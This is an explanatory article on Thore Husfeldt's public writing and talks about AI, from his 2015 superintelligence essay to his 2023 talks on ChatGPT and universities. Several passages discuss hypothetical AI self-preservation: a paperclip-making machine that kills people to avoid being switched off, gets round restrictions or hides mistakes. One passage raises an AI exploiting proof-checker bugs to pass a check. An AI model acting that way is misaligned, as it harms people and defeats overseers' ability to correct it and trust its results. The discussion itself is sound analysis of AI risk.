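# Thore Husfeldt's Danish-language public outreach on artificial intelligence and its risks

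## Husfeldt's work and his 2015 argument about superintelligence

Thore Husfeldt is a theoretical computer scientist who works in Denmark and Sweden and explains algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) to general audiences, many of them Danish. He has spent decades looking for efficient algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers carry out. He finished school in 1987 at the Danish upper secondary school in Flensburg, just south of the border, according to the press notice *Duborgstudent er dobbelt professor* (2019). According to his own news page, he accepted a permanent position at the IT University of Copenhagen in June 2008 and kept the one he had at Lund University. The IT University made him a professor from 1 October 2019, a title he also holds at Lund. In the university's announcement that November, *Newly appointed professor makes hard explanations easy*, he says he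 would rather use the chair to reach a wide audience than to probe very deep into one field. He devoted his inaugural lecture to explaining algorithms.

Husfeldt's research explains much of his view of AI. Computer scientists call a problem computationally hard when every known method for solving it needs time that grows explosively with the problem's size. A standard example is graph colouring, where the task is to colour n points with as few colours as possible so that any two points joined by a line have different colours. According to Husfeldt's news page, researchers cut the running time from about 3^n steps to 2.4423^n and then to 2.3236^n, before he and his co-authors reached roughly 2^n. For 100 points, this reduces the number of steps from about 5 × 10^47 to about 10^30, which would still take a computer doing a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years. The title of a 2024 paper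 on the publication list *Thore Husfeldt* poses the question of whether 1.9999^n is possible, and the method in the paper depends on an unproved conjecture. Someone who has worked this hard to reduce running times will not readily believe that faster machines can solve every problem.

### The review of Bostrom's book

Husfeldt set out his argument about AI risk in a review of *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI with superhuman abilities would be humanity's last invention, and quite possibly the end of humanity. Husfeldt (2015) responded in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"), published in the Swedish philosophy journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, and put an English version on his blog. The essay did not appear in Danish, but he returns to its ideas when he talks to Danes, and even retells Bostrom's story about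 paperclips.

The essay's working definition of a superintelligence is a hypothetical agent much smarter than the best human minds in every cognitive activity, including scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. Husfeldt grants that nobody agrees on what intelligence is, but thinks most of Bostrom's points hold up without a stricter definition. Bostrom describes several routes to such an agent. Engineers might simulate a brain neuron by neuron, or alter human beings with implants or genetic selection. Intelligence might also emerge in a large network such as the internet, or programmers might write it as software. Husfeldt wrote in 2015 that none of these techniques had come close to the intelligence of even a dimwit.

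Husfeldt agrees with Bostrom about the danger such an agent would pose. He explains the control problem, which is how to make a very capable AI act as its makers intend, through Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine told to make paperclips. The machine might turn everything into paperclips, including people. Given a more careful order, it might first raise its own intelligence to get better at making paperclips, and rebuild the solar system as microprocessors. Husfeldt's own example is Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, played by Mickey Mouse in Disney's *Fantasia*, who orders an enchanted broom to fill a bathtub and cannot make it stop. He suggests that a superintelligent broom would simply have killed the apprentice and thrown his body into the tub, without any malice, because a body is 70 percent water and this would be a quick and elegant way to do the job. He adds that programmers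 and lawmakers already know that if an instruction can be misread, someone or something will misread it.

The problem is also institutional, since companies or armies in hard competition have little reason to stop if they fear losing the race. Husfeldt responds to the popular question of why we could not just pull the plug by saying that there may be no plug, and by asking who "we" are. Even if that were settled, somebody would still have to write down human values precisely enough for a machine, which philosophers have been working on throughout the history of philosophy.

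### Turing's library

Husfeldt disagrees with Bostrom about whether anyone will ever find such a machine. He starts from functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what a process computes, whatever it runs on. He sees this assumption behind Bostrom's whole book and accepts it for the sake of argument. If it is right, an accurate simulation of a brain's processes would itself be a mind, with experiences and a will, and questions about intelligence become questions about computation.

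Husfeldt next adapts the library imagined by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, which holds every possible book of a certain format, nearly all of them gibberish. Husfeldt's version holds every possible computer program, and he names it after Alan Turing, the mathematician who first described a universal computing machine. One volume contains the one-line exercise that prints "Hello, world!", and another contains Eliza, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist by rearranging the user's own words. Under functionalism, some volume also describes Einstein's brain. Whether asked to add 5 + 5, say if it likes Brahms, or prove the Riemann hypothesis, that program would answer as Einstein would have. Husfeldt argues that some volume must also describe a mind far more intelligent than any human one. Otherwise, evolution on one planet would have produced the best problem-solver logically possible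 within a few million generations, which he finds unlikely and rather smug to believe.

So the monster exists, in the sense that a very large number exists. Husfeldt calls it a fallacy to conclude that a patient computer will sooner or later find it by exhaustive search, that is, by trying every possibility. A footnote gives the arithmetic. Programs in Lisp, the language he picks for the library, use an alphabet of at most 128 symbols, so there are 128^13 programs of length 13, or about 2.5 × 10^27. A computer doing 10^9 steps a second since the Big Bang, 14 billion years ago, would have done about 4.4 × 10^26 steps by now. It would have checked all programs of length 12 in some 600 million years, but those of length 13 would take 78 billion. The "Hello, world!" program has 23 symbols, and checking all programs of that length would take around 10^32 years. A million such machines, running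 since the Big Bang, would have got as far as length 15. The estimate is generous, since it counts one step for looking at each program and none for running it.

This is why Husfeldt objects to Bostrom's remark that once researchers can automatically emulate small quantities of brain tissue, the rest is a matter of scaling. Husfeldt sees scaling as the whole problem. Biologists have had the wiring map of a roundworm with 302 neurons since the mid-1980s. He says a functionalist can still be unimpressed by the prospects of AI.

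The counting is right, but it only shows that nobody will find a superintelligence by trying everything. To conclude that nobody will find one at all, Husfeldt needs a further premise, that no much better way of searching is available, and he knows this. He points out that nature found one of the monsters in the library, the human brain, through hundreds of millions of years of mutation and selection. There must then be a path of stepwise improvements, but "We just don't know how to recognise, nor efficiently follow this gradient." Artificial evolution might also produce intelligence, but engineers would have to simulate whole competitive environments, with the brains inside them, instead of a single brain. He considered machine learning, in which a system picks up statistical patterns from data without any attempt to model thought, an unlikely path. His doubts reflect the general experience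 of his field, where after more than a generation of serious work nobody knows anything better than exhaustive search for many innocent-looking problems.

If all this is correct, he writes, worrying about superintelligence makes no more sense than worrying about overpopulation on Venus. But he then partly retreats, admitting that he is staking the future of human civilisation on the hardness of a problem he cannot define. If he is wrong and Bostrom is right, he writes, humanity will soon be dead unless it invests in Bostrom's research. He concludes that it may be wise to take the worry seriously anyway, much as Pascal argued for belief in God by weighing what one stands to lose. This is an odd conclusion, because it makes the practical advice nearly independent of the arithmetic. The advice holds as long as the probability that he is wrong is not negligible, and Husfeldt offers no way to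 estimate that probability.

He also lists research that he thinks is worth doing whether or not a dangerous superintelligence ever appears. One topic is how to encode human values in a form algorithms can use. This already matters, because algorithms far below superintelligence choose people's news, set their insurance premiums and filter their friends and potential spouses. Another is program verification, which means proving mathematically that code meets its specification. This is very difficult even for short programs. The list also includes game theory and incentive design. He speculates that if the public came to see general AI as a threat, researchers would have to move it in their grant applications from "Goals" to "Ethical considerations", next to runaway viruses and nuclear disasters.

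### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg who had reviewed Bostrom's book favourably, answered on his blog on 16 April 2015. In *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, Häggström (2015) praises Husfeldt for avoiding both straw men and obvious fallacies, and says that nearly every other critic of Bostrom resorts to one or the other.

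Häggström's main objection is that exhaustive search is the best one can do only in a library without any order, where finding a good book doesn't help the reader find a better one. Turing's library cannot be like that, or programmers would never manage to write anything useful. Häggström compares it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Library of Mendel", which contains all possible DNA sequences. Viable organisms are as rare there as good programs are in Turing's library, yet evolution found a great many of them. He recalls that William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, tried to prove Darwinian evolution impossible by quietly assuming a library with no structure. Häggström adds that Husfeldt is an honest thinker and makes no such pretence. The two still differ in their intuitions. Häggström finds nature's success very suggestive, and human designers can also make clever large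 jumps, while evolution can only take small steps. He saw a good chance of superintelligence before the end of the century, "and perhaps a lot sooner than that".

Häggström also thinks hardness theory is less relevant than Husfeldt supposes. Its central conjecture, P ≠ NP, is that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. Häggström believes it too, but he does not see why it should be much of an obstacle, since people do plenty of wonderful things without fast solutions to the hardest problems in NP. He also asks whether Husfeldt really means that the computation needed to simulate a brain grows exponentially with the brain's size. To him, the growth looks closer to proportional.

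In the comments, Husfeldt replied that he had not claimed exponential time and had "cherry-picked" the passage to show how little Bostrom cares about scaling. He argued that a problem can be infeasible without requiring exponential time. If the work grows with the square of the number of neurons, a brain with 10^9 neurons needs 10^18 operations for one update. At perhaps 100 updates a second, he would need 100 billion computers to simulate Einstein, and the simulated Einstein might still do nothing but drool. He also joked that people already have a pleasant, traditional way to produce new brains, by having children.

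A commenter asked why the estimated time should be quadratic when each neuron has only about a thousand connections, and Husfeldt conceded that there was no reason for it. With a thousand connections per neuron, the estimate falls from 100 billion of his computers to about 100,000. His answers in the thread are about brain simulation. On the structure of the library, he adds only that whenever he starts on such calculations, he thinks "why should that be easy?" Another commenter objected to his dismissal of machine learning, saying that researchers were moving to it because it worked better.

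### What happened to the argument

That commenter was right, and the reason exposes the essay's weak point. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict and produce text. Its training starts with arbitrary weights and a great deal of text. The program measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats. The list of these directions is called the gradient, the same word Husfeldt used for the path he thought nobody knew how to follow. The computation needed for each step depends on the number of weights, not on the number of possible combinations of weights, so the explosion in his footnote does not affect it.

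The prediction error is called loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) shows it falling over time for models from Anthropic, the AI company where Kaplan is chief science officer, and from its competitor OpenAI. Loss measures how well a model compresses text, before any further training in solving problems or being helpful, so it does not measure intelligence itself. But it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be.

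backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, that Anthropic has said most of its frontier models took no more than 10^26 operations to train. A reply adds that the strongest may have taken more. Husfeldt's imaginary computer, running since the Big Bang, would have completed 4 × 10^26 steps and still be working through the programs of length 13. A training operation is not quite the same as a step in his footnote, but the comparison would hold under any conversion between them.

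In his essay, Husfeldt imagined asking a program equal to Einstein's brain to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. This example came true in a way on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Rubinstein recounts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. Nobody found the proof by searching through every possible text, since even with just one symbol from Husfeldt's alphabet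 per line, the number of candidates of that length would have some 36 million digits.

In 2015 Husfeldt doubted that statistical learning was a path to intelligence at all, and that doubt has fared badly. Häggström's view that the library has enough structure to navigate has fared much better. But Husfeldt never predicted that a machine would fail at the Riemann hypothesis. The program in his example only had to answer as Einstein would, and Einstein might well have had no answer. Nor does a theorem found by a mathematician together with Claude amount to a superintelligence, which has to be better than people at everything. Husfeldt could still argue that the slope machine learning follows will level off before it gets there, since following a slope downhill doesn't guarantee where it ends.

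The hardness results still hold, but they concern the worst case. A problem is hard in this sense if no method solves all its instances quickly, though many instances may be easy. A Swedish commenter under Häggström's post said that choosing sensible weights for a neural network is an NP problem. Finding the best weights is indeed hard in the worst case, but training works because engineers accept good weights and do not face an adversary who picks the worst possible data. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but it was still unproven in late November 2026, as Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, an account of a public attempt at the problem by a fleet of AI agents. A few days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported rumors of unpublished breakthroughs but still treated the question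 as open.

AI has meanwhile added to the evidence that some computational problems are hard. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. The theorem is that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n by n table of numbers, with a number of operations that grows only as a fixed power of n. Anthropic proved the stronger lower bound, exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n but stays below exponential growth. Husfeldt's bleak summary of his field, that for most computational problems we do not know what to do, is compatible with the success of machine learning, but he was wrong to assume that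 building an intelligent program is one of those problems.

His advice to study program verification has held up best. During 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including bugs in the programs that check Lean proofs, and some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit such a bug rather than do the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls the worry about exploitation theoretical, but he had built a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof. The checker cannot accept a false proof if the usual axioms of set theory are sound. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Husfeldt's essay traces the difficulty to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which he summarises, rather loosely, as showing that formal systems cannot reason about the behaviour of formal systems. They can, as Breitner's checker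 demonstrates, but a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the grounds for trusting it have to come from outside the system.

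## Explaining AI and its dangers to Danes before ChatGPT

Four years after his essay on superintelligence, Husfeldt presented the subject to a Danish audience, though by then he was more worried about something else. On 25 April 2019, the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU) published a Danish-language interview with him to advertise his talk there that day. The talk was part of Forskningens Døgn, an annual science festival organised by Denmark's research ministry. The festival's Bestil en Forsker ("Book a researcher") scheme drew more than 27,000 people to 672 talks that year, an average of about 40 per talk.

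Vibeke Arildsen, a press adviser at the university, interviewed Husfeldt for *Skal vi frygte kunstig intelligens?* ("Should we fear artificial intelligence?") (Arildsen, 2019). The article begins with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that true AI could mean the end of humanity, then turns to the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. Husfeldt says in the interview that we are still far from runaway robots. He had already discussed killer robots in March 2017 with the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh, a guest on Cast IT, the popular science podcast Husfeldt hosted at the university. According to ITU's English description of the episode, they talked about the fair allocation of donor kidneys, autonomous cars, and killer robots of every kind, from autonomous weapons to the Singularity, the hypothetical moment when machines outgrow human control.

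### Chess and faces

He bases this view on a distinction between specific and general AI. A specific AI does one well-defined task. His example is a chess computer, which handles one narrow part of a decision process very well. A general AI could handle tasks beyond any fixed range, and robots could decide on their own to turn on us only if researchers managed to build one, which nobody had done by 2019. Arildsen paraphrases him as adding that specific AIs have no thoughts or will of their own, cannot solve tasks that are not clearly defined, and cannot set themselves new tasks as people can. In slides from two years earlier, Thomas Bolander, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Denmark, similarly described the AI systems of the day as specialised. He attributed their success more to computing power and data than to new algorithms with higher cognitive abilities (Bolander, 2017).

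General AI has proved harder than researchers expected, Husfeldt argues, because they misjudged what intelligence is. When Turing wrote the first research article on AI in 1950, people thought chess was a good measure of intelligence because chess players are often brilliant. Telling faces apart seemed trivial because most one-year-olds can do it, but it turned out to be harder for computers than chess.

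The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program can list the legal moves, look several moves ahead and score the resulting positions. Recognising an aunt is harder to program, because nobody can write down the rules they use to do it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same observation in the 1980s, and researchers call it Moravec's paradox. Turing's position was more careful than the intuition Husfeldt describes. His article mentions chess as the starting point many people would prefer, but also suggests giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English as one would teach a child, and recommends trying both approaches.

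By the time of the interview, machines had become good at recognising faces too. Engineers achieved this by training neural networks on huge collections of labelled pictures, the kind of statistical learning Husfeldt had considered an unlikely path to intelligence in 2015. This is consistent with his distinction, because a program that recognises faces is still a specific AI. But it shows that a task can go from baffling to routine within a few years without anybody working out the rules.

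The interview's claim about loosely defined tasks has become outdated fastest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for it. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In March 2025 METR put the best model's time horizon at about an hour on a set of largely software tasks. The figure had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years, and it has grown a great deal since. A model that takes on a long job has to divide it into smaller tasks along the way, which is closer to what machines could not do according to the interview, although METR's tasks have checkable answers and could be seen as just long tasks with clear definitions. The interview's standard for general AI is only that it can do more than delimited tasks, and by that standard these models are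 at least partly general. METR's measurements have no bearing on whether the models have thoughts or a will of their own.

### A million paperclips

Husfeldt tells Arildsen that a general AI would not have to be malicious, or even particularly clever, to wipe out humanity, and illustrates this with his own version of Bostrom's paperclip example. Somebody asks a computer to make one million paperclips as cheaply as possible. The computer cannot finish the job if it does not exist, and the greatest threat to its existence is people. Husfeldt says that unless we tell it not to kill everyone, it will do so before it makes the first paperclip. He adds that there are also scenarios in which an AI is as malicious towards us as we are towards other species.

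The first half of the reasoning holds for a machine whose goal is a state of the world, in this case a million finished paperclips. The machine must also plan, by predicting where different actions would lead and choosing among them, and its model of the world must include itself as something people can switch off. A chess computer plans deeply but does not resist being unplugged, because its model contains only chess pieces. A planner that could predict being switched off would have a reason to prevent it, whatever its task, even without hatred or fear of death. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence: machines with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

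It takes much more to get from there to killing everyone. Suppose that people would interrupt an order for a million paperclips with probability q if the machine simply filled it, that an attempt to kill everyone would succeed with probability s, and that people would switch the machine off after a failed attempt. Then filling the order succeeds with probability 1 − q and attacking first succeeds with probability s at most, so the attack makes sense only if s is greater than 1 − q. Hardly anyone has a reason to stop such an order, which takes roughly a tonne of steel wire. If q is one in a thousand, the machine has to be more than 99.9 percent sure that its attack would succeed.

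Husfeldt's wording makes the attack an even worse plan, since he asks for the paperclips to be made as cheaply as possible and killing almost eight billion people would be expensive. Afterwards the machine would have to run the mines, steelworks and power stations by itself. The calculation changes if the order has no upper limit, or if it requires so much of the world that people are bound to object. Bostrom also pointed out that a fixed number is less safe than it looks. A machine whose only goal is to have made a million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has, and might keep checking forever at any expense. In Husfeldt's version, though, the demand for cheapness also counts against endless checking.

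His remark that the AI need not be especially clever is half right. A fairly simple planner could work out that people might switch it off, but only an extremely capable one could do what the machine does next in the story. In Husfeldt's 2015 version, the machine first becomes that capable by raising its own intelligence. The 2019 version leaves this step out. Without it, a machine that reasoned in the same way would do smaller things, such as getting round a restriction or hiding a mistake that might lead somebody to stop it. These would make a much less entertaining story, but a machine could do them long before it could fight a war. Telling it not to kill anyone would not help much, because it would still be allowed to lock everybody up.

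Husfeldt calls the paperclip example fictional and absurd, but says the potential for something similar now exists for the first time in history. This is hard to reconcile with his view that such catastrophes are still far off, unless by "potential" he means only that people are now trying to build general AI.

Husfeldt turns to research funding because researchers are trying to build general AI. According to him, applications for AI grants typically named it as the long-term goal. He asks whether a funder should reject or support an application that says the project, if it works, may be a first step towards general AI. He does not answer, but he imagines that growing attention to the risks could lead to AI researchers having to account for safety in their project descriptions, as researchers on infectious diseases already do. In his 2015 essay, he had joked about moving general AI from "Goals"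 to "Ethical considerations", but here he presents the same idea as a fairly sober prediction.

Rejecting applications for that one sentence would mainly teach applicants to delete it. A safety account is the better idea, though the comparison with infectious diseases is imperfect. A laboratory usually knows which virus it has and how the virus spreads, so it can choose suitable precautions. AI researchers often find out what a system can do only after training it. A rule for grants would also miss the companies that build the strongest models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not depend on research councils for money.

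### Surveillance

Husfeldt's main concern in the interview, however, is that people whose values he does not share will use AI as a weapon. He thinks AI and other digital technologies already make possible a total surveillance that the East German regime could only dream of. He is not afraid that general AI will develop values different from ours.

East Germany's surveillance took a lot of labour. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and even more informants, for a population of some 16 million. People had to follow suspects, open letters and type reports. Software can do much of this for everyone at once. Other Danes were also making the comparison. Birkholm (2018) calls Facebook a plague on democracy in the essay *Facebook*, and describes today's public as a population of informants. Birkholm begins by observing that people born after 1980 have practically no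 living memory of the Iron Curtain. Husfeldt is old enough to remember it, having finished school in West Germany two years before the Berlin Wall fell.

Surveillance is hard to argue against, he says, because it can also do a lot of good. He imagines a man who orders three large draught beers in an hour at a bar and then gets into his car to drive home. The man's credit card, phone and car locking system all leave digital traces, and a system that combined them could in principle stop him before he drives drunk. It is hard to maintain that his privacy matters more than preventing him from running over a group of schoolchildren.

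Husfeldt has chosen the case well, because the man is about to break the law, the victims are easy to picture, and what he would lose seems small. But nobody can know in advance which customer will drive drunk, so the system has to track all of them, including the majority who will take the bus. It will also make mistakes, because someone who pays for three beers may have shared them with two friends. An 80-kilogram man who drank all three himself would be over Denmark's limit of 0.5 per mille, but a much heavier man might not be. An alcohol lock, which keeps the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test, would protect the schoolchildren better without using anybody's bank records. The example therefore makes a weaker case for total surveillance than it first seems to. Husfeldt's worry still holds, because people rarely compare the alternatives so carefully after an accident,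 and a later government with other values would inherit whatever system they had built.

Denmark faced a real choice of this kind during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the authorities wanted an app to warn people who had been near someone infected. BARC's *Mikkel Thorup about digital contact tracing* (2020) describes an episode of Cast IT about the app, SmitteStop. Husfeldt and his guest, Thorup, both belong to BARC, a Copenhagen research centre for algorithms, and Thorup had served on the scientific board that advised the authorities. SmitteStop used a privacy-preserving method in which phones that come close to each other exchange random codes over Bluetooth. A user who tests positive can publish the codes their phone has sent, and every other phone checks for itself whether it has received any of them. People learn that they may be infected without any authority getting a list of who met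 whom. The story about the driver leaves out this option of getting the benefit without the surveillance.

Husfeldt's present-day example is China, which, as Arildsen puts it, uses cameras and facial recognition on a large scale to make sure that people behave properly. He concludes that a catastrophe doesn't require computers cleverer than us, because the technology is already good enough for every totalitarian scenario. In a society that watches everything we do, he says, we have in a way become robots ourselves. If anything, he underestimated how much further the technology could go. Police can use cameras to find a person, but in 2019 a government still needed a great many people to read letters and conversations and work out what they meant. Language models can now do much of that reading.

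The European Union has since restricted such cameras. Its AI Act of 2024 prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing persons, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. The ban has applied since February 2025, but it does not bind the Danish police, because Denmark has an opt-out from EU justice policy. Recital 41 of the Act confirms that the opt-out covers this rule, which leaves the matter to Danish law. Denmark must still observe the Act's ban on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. Sweden, where Husfeldt also works, has no such opt-out and can use the exceptions only if it passes its own law. The University of Gothenburg's *AI forces democratic society to rethink* reports on Swedish legislation to allow real-time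 facial recognition. It also mentions that Sweden's social insurance agency has turned to machine learning to profile parents who misreport their leave. Like the system in Husfeldt's bar, these profiles are meant to identify offenders from the traces they leave.

### Algorithms that people can understand

Husfeldt gave his inaugural lecture as professor, "Algorithms, Explained", at ITU on 5 November 2019. One theme was that somebody has to be able to explain the decisions algorithms make about citizens. The title and published abstract are in English. According to BARC's *Inaugural Lecture by Professor Thore Husfeldt* (2019), he planned to cover 25,000 years of people discovering universal ways to describe things, first quantities, words and music, and finally processes. An algorithm, in this account, is a universal description of how to do something. He would then turn to how computer scientists'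 values have changed over the last 50 years, "from correctness and efficiency to privacy and fairness", with explainability playing a big part. The recording on ITU's *Inaugural Lecture by Professor Thore Husfeldt* has 1,177 views.

Husfeldt argues for explainability in an interview about his appointment, which ITU published the same day. He says that citizens must be able to ask for an explanation of every law that affects their lives, and that algorithms are now part of how governments make policy. His example is the age of majority, which is already a simple algorithm because a person is an adult when at least 18 years have passed since their birth. He says one could make it more accurate by considering maturity, intelligence and the influence of alcohol, but we don't want to for democratic reasons.

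This argument is better than it may look. Everyone knows some 17-year-olds who are more grown-up than some 20-year-olds, so we know the rule makes mistakes. But anyone can check the result with a birth certificate, and no official can bend the rule for people they like. The rule also needs only one piece of information, while a system that measured maturity would have to collect data on how every teenager behaves. In this case, the explainable rule therefore also requires less surveillance. Denmark's drink-driving limit is likewise the same for everyone, although some people drive worse at 0.4 per mille than others do at 0.6.

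The example does not apply to every decision. A patient with a suspicious scan may well sensibly prefer a program that finds more tumours to one whose results can be explained. Husfeldt's argument is strongest where the state uses its power over people who have not agreed to it and need to be able to object.

He also says that as technology takes over more decisions, the explanations have to be available in the mathematics. This demand is too weak for a neural network. Anyone with the weights has all of its mathematics and can repeat every multiplication, but a parent cannot learn from a billion multiplications why an agency picked them out for a check. The parent needs an explanation they can understand and dispute. A rule like the age of majority provides one because somebody chose a simple procedure from the start.

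Ten days after the lecture, the Danish edition of the trade publication Computerworld ran an interview with Mikkel Flyverbom of Copenhagen Business School. In the headline of *Dansk professor*, Jacobsen (2019) questions whether demanding transparency in data and algorithms can solve anything at all. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks publishing the code is enough, but it largely doesn't apply to Husfeldt's age rule, which most people can use without seeing any code. Danish politicians had also taken up AI. In *Ane Halsboe-Jørgensens tale ved informationsmødet om projektet "Algoritmer, data og demokrati"*, a speech from February 2020, the research minister, Halsboe-Jørgensen (2020), called for a constructive and critical approach to AI and praised the project's funders for bringing computer scientists together with researchers from the humanities and social sciences.

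Husfeldt also explained algorithms to a general audience in two other Danish-language appearances from these years, though neither was about AI risk. BARC's *Green algorithms reduce power consumption* (2020) summarises an interview with the magazine *Samvirke* in which he explained that more efficient algorithms reduce the world's electricity use. On 20 September 2022, ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he appeared on the news programme *Deadline* to mark the tenth anniversary of the dating app Tinder. He talked about matching algorithms, which pair people up according to what they want or need (BARC, *Thore Husfeldt explains the algorithms behind Tinder*, 2022).

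## Universities, ChatGPT and the Danish debate from 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January Husfeldt was explaining it to colleagues at the IT University. According to the dean's newsletter, ITU's *ChatGPT* (2023), he spoke at a department meeting on 17 January and was due to speak at two more in March. The university had decided not to ban chatbots at every exam, but it compared handing in a chatbot's answers to letting another person do the assignment, which was already cheating. It also conceded that it could hardly stop students from using ChatGPT while they prepared.

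On 12 April 2023 Husfeldt, by then deputy head of department for teaching, spoke on the subject to a much larger audience at a conference on AI and knowledge at the University of Copenhagen. Lex.dk, Denmark's national online encyclopedia, held the conference with organisations of Danish universities, university colleges, upper secondary schools and libraries. More than 300 people came, including several members of parliament who speak for their parties on education and research. More than 14,000 had watched at least part of it on YouTube by the time Mølgaard (2023) wrote to parliament's committee on digitalisation and IT, offering to present the conference's white paper in person. The committee's files for May include the letter and the white paper, lex.dk's *Videnssøgning, uddannelse og forskning* (2023) ("Searching for knowledge, education and research"). Lex.dk's editors wrote the white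 paper's Danish summaries of the talks, so the wording of Husfeldt's argument below is largely theirs.

### Five reasons to have universities

Husfeldt starts with the internet. Many people believe they know much more than they did in the 1990s, but he suspects they have only become more careless about acquiring knowledge, since they can always google things. In his view, status has shifted from knowing things to having opinions, yet people need background knowledge more than ever to find their way through all the information.

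Search engines, libraries and encyclopedias give everyone access to knowledge. Language models, Husfeldt argues, automate what universities have considered their core. They can gather and summarise knowledge, and they meet degree programmes' demands for impeccable presentation, conformity, reflection, analysis, creativity and wit. In 2015 he thought machine learning an unlikely path to intelligence, so this is quite a concession. He sees a choice between wanting to know more as a species and leaving the reflection to ChatGPT.

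To choose sensibly, universities have to know what they are for, and Husfeldt offers five answers that he considers equally valid. In the Enlightenment view, people are born imperfect and education forms them into something better. Economists would say that students acquire skills other people need. Some students come for status and influential friends, and Husfeldt passes on the old advice to surround yourself with wealthy people and then marry for love. Others come for the experience and treat university as a project of self-realisation. Politicians use universities for their own purposes, such as moving jobs out of the big cities.

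ChatGPT threatens some of these purposes much more than others. A student who leaves the thinking to a chatbot skips the part that was supposed to improve them, and may not learn any skills either. But wealthy classmates are still as useful, student life is still as pleasant, and a campus in a provincial town still brings the same jobs. A university could therefore stop educating people and still have plenty of applicants. Husfeldt expects some institutions to demand more knowledge and understanding, and others to be tempted by chatbots because they are accessible and make results more equal.

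He is sure that society will still need capable graduates. He gives the example of a software company that until now has needed both its very good programmers and its weaker ones. GitHub Copilot, a tool that automates basic programming, makes a good programmer much more productive, but a weaker programmer who uses it never becomes better than Copilot itself. He thinks that in the long run AI will make the best people better and the less skilled superfluous.

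This is compatible with AI helping weak workers most. If two programmers produce work of quality 3 and 5 and the tool produces 6, both will hand in 6, and the one who started at 3 has gained more. But the employer can now get a 6 without either of them. The example also leaves out that the tool keeps improving. Copilot in 2023 mostly completed lines and short functions, and coding agents now write whole programs, so a university that trains people to stay above the tool has to keep guessing how good it will be when they graduate.

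### What an essay proves

Ten days before the conference, Husfeldt had discussed similar topics in English on the philosopher John Danaher's podcast. In the episode, *GPT* (2023), he describes four purposes that a degree might serve and how GPT disrupts them. He and Danaher then discuss signalling, the theory that a degree is valuable partly because it shows employers abilities they cannot observe directly. Technologies like GPT weaken some of these signals, along with some forms of assessment.

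An invented example, not one of Husfeldt's, shows how this works. Suppose half of all students are strong and half are weak, and a strong one is worth 10,000 kroner more to an employer, who cannot tell them apart. A good 30-page essay takes a strong student 40 hours and a weak one 150. If an hour's effort costs either of them 100 kroner, the essay costs the strong student 4,000 kroner and the weak one 15,000. An employer who pays 10,000 kroner extra for a good essay will get essays only from strong students, because a weak student would lose 5,000 by writing one. This works even if the employer doesn't care what the essay is about, as long as the extra pay is more than the essay costs a strong student and less than it costs a weak one.

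With a chatbot, either student can produce the essay in an hour, at a cost of 100 kroner. Everyone hands one in, and the employer, who knows that only half of them are strong, can pay no more than 5,000 kroner extra for each. The strong student's gain falls from 6,000 to 4,900 kroner, and the weak student's rises from nothing to 4,900. Together they are better off than before, since nobody spends 40 hours on an essay to show their ability. If education were only signalling, ChatGPT would have saved everyone a lot of work. It does harm if the employer needs to know which student is which, for instance to decide who should design a bridge, or if students used to learn something by writing the essay. Economists have long disputed how much of a degree's value comes from learning and how much from signalling, and Alexander and Belloni examine how AI affects both in *AI and the Sustainability of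 the Signaling and Human Capital Roles*.

Husfeldt gives the same reasoning, without the economics, in his talk in Copenhagen. Before November 2022, he says, a student needed time, intelligence and social skills to write a 30-page essay, but now ChatGPT can produce one in seconds. Universities judge students only by what they hand in, often without supervising the work, so the result is no longer much evidence of the student's skills.

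He recommends that education set stringent requirements for knowledge, ability, understanding and analysis, and that assessment be valid and sustainable. Valid assessment tests the learner rather than the learner's chatbot, and sustainable assessment takes far less effort than producing the work. Sustainability in this sense is a computer scientist's idea, as it recalls the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Essays used to be slow to write and quick to mark, but a student with a chatbot can now generate in seconds what a teacher may need an hour to read. Using another chatbot to mark the essays would not solve this, because nobody would then have tested the student.

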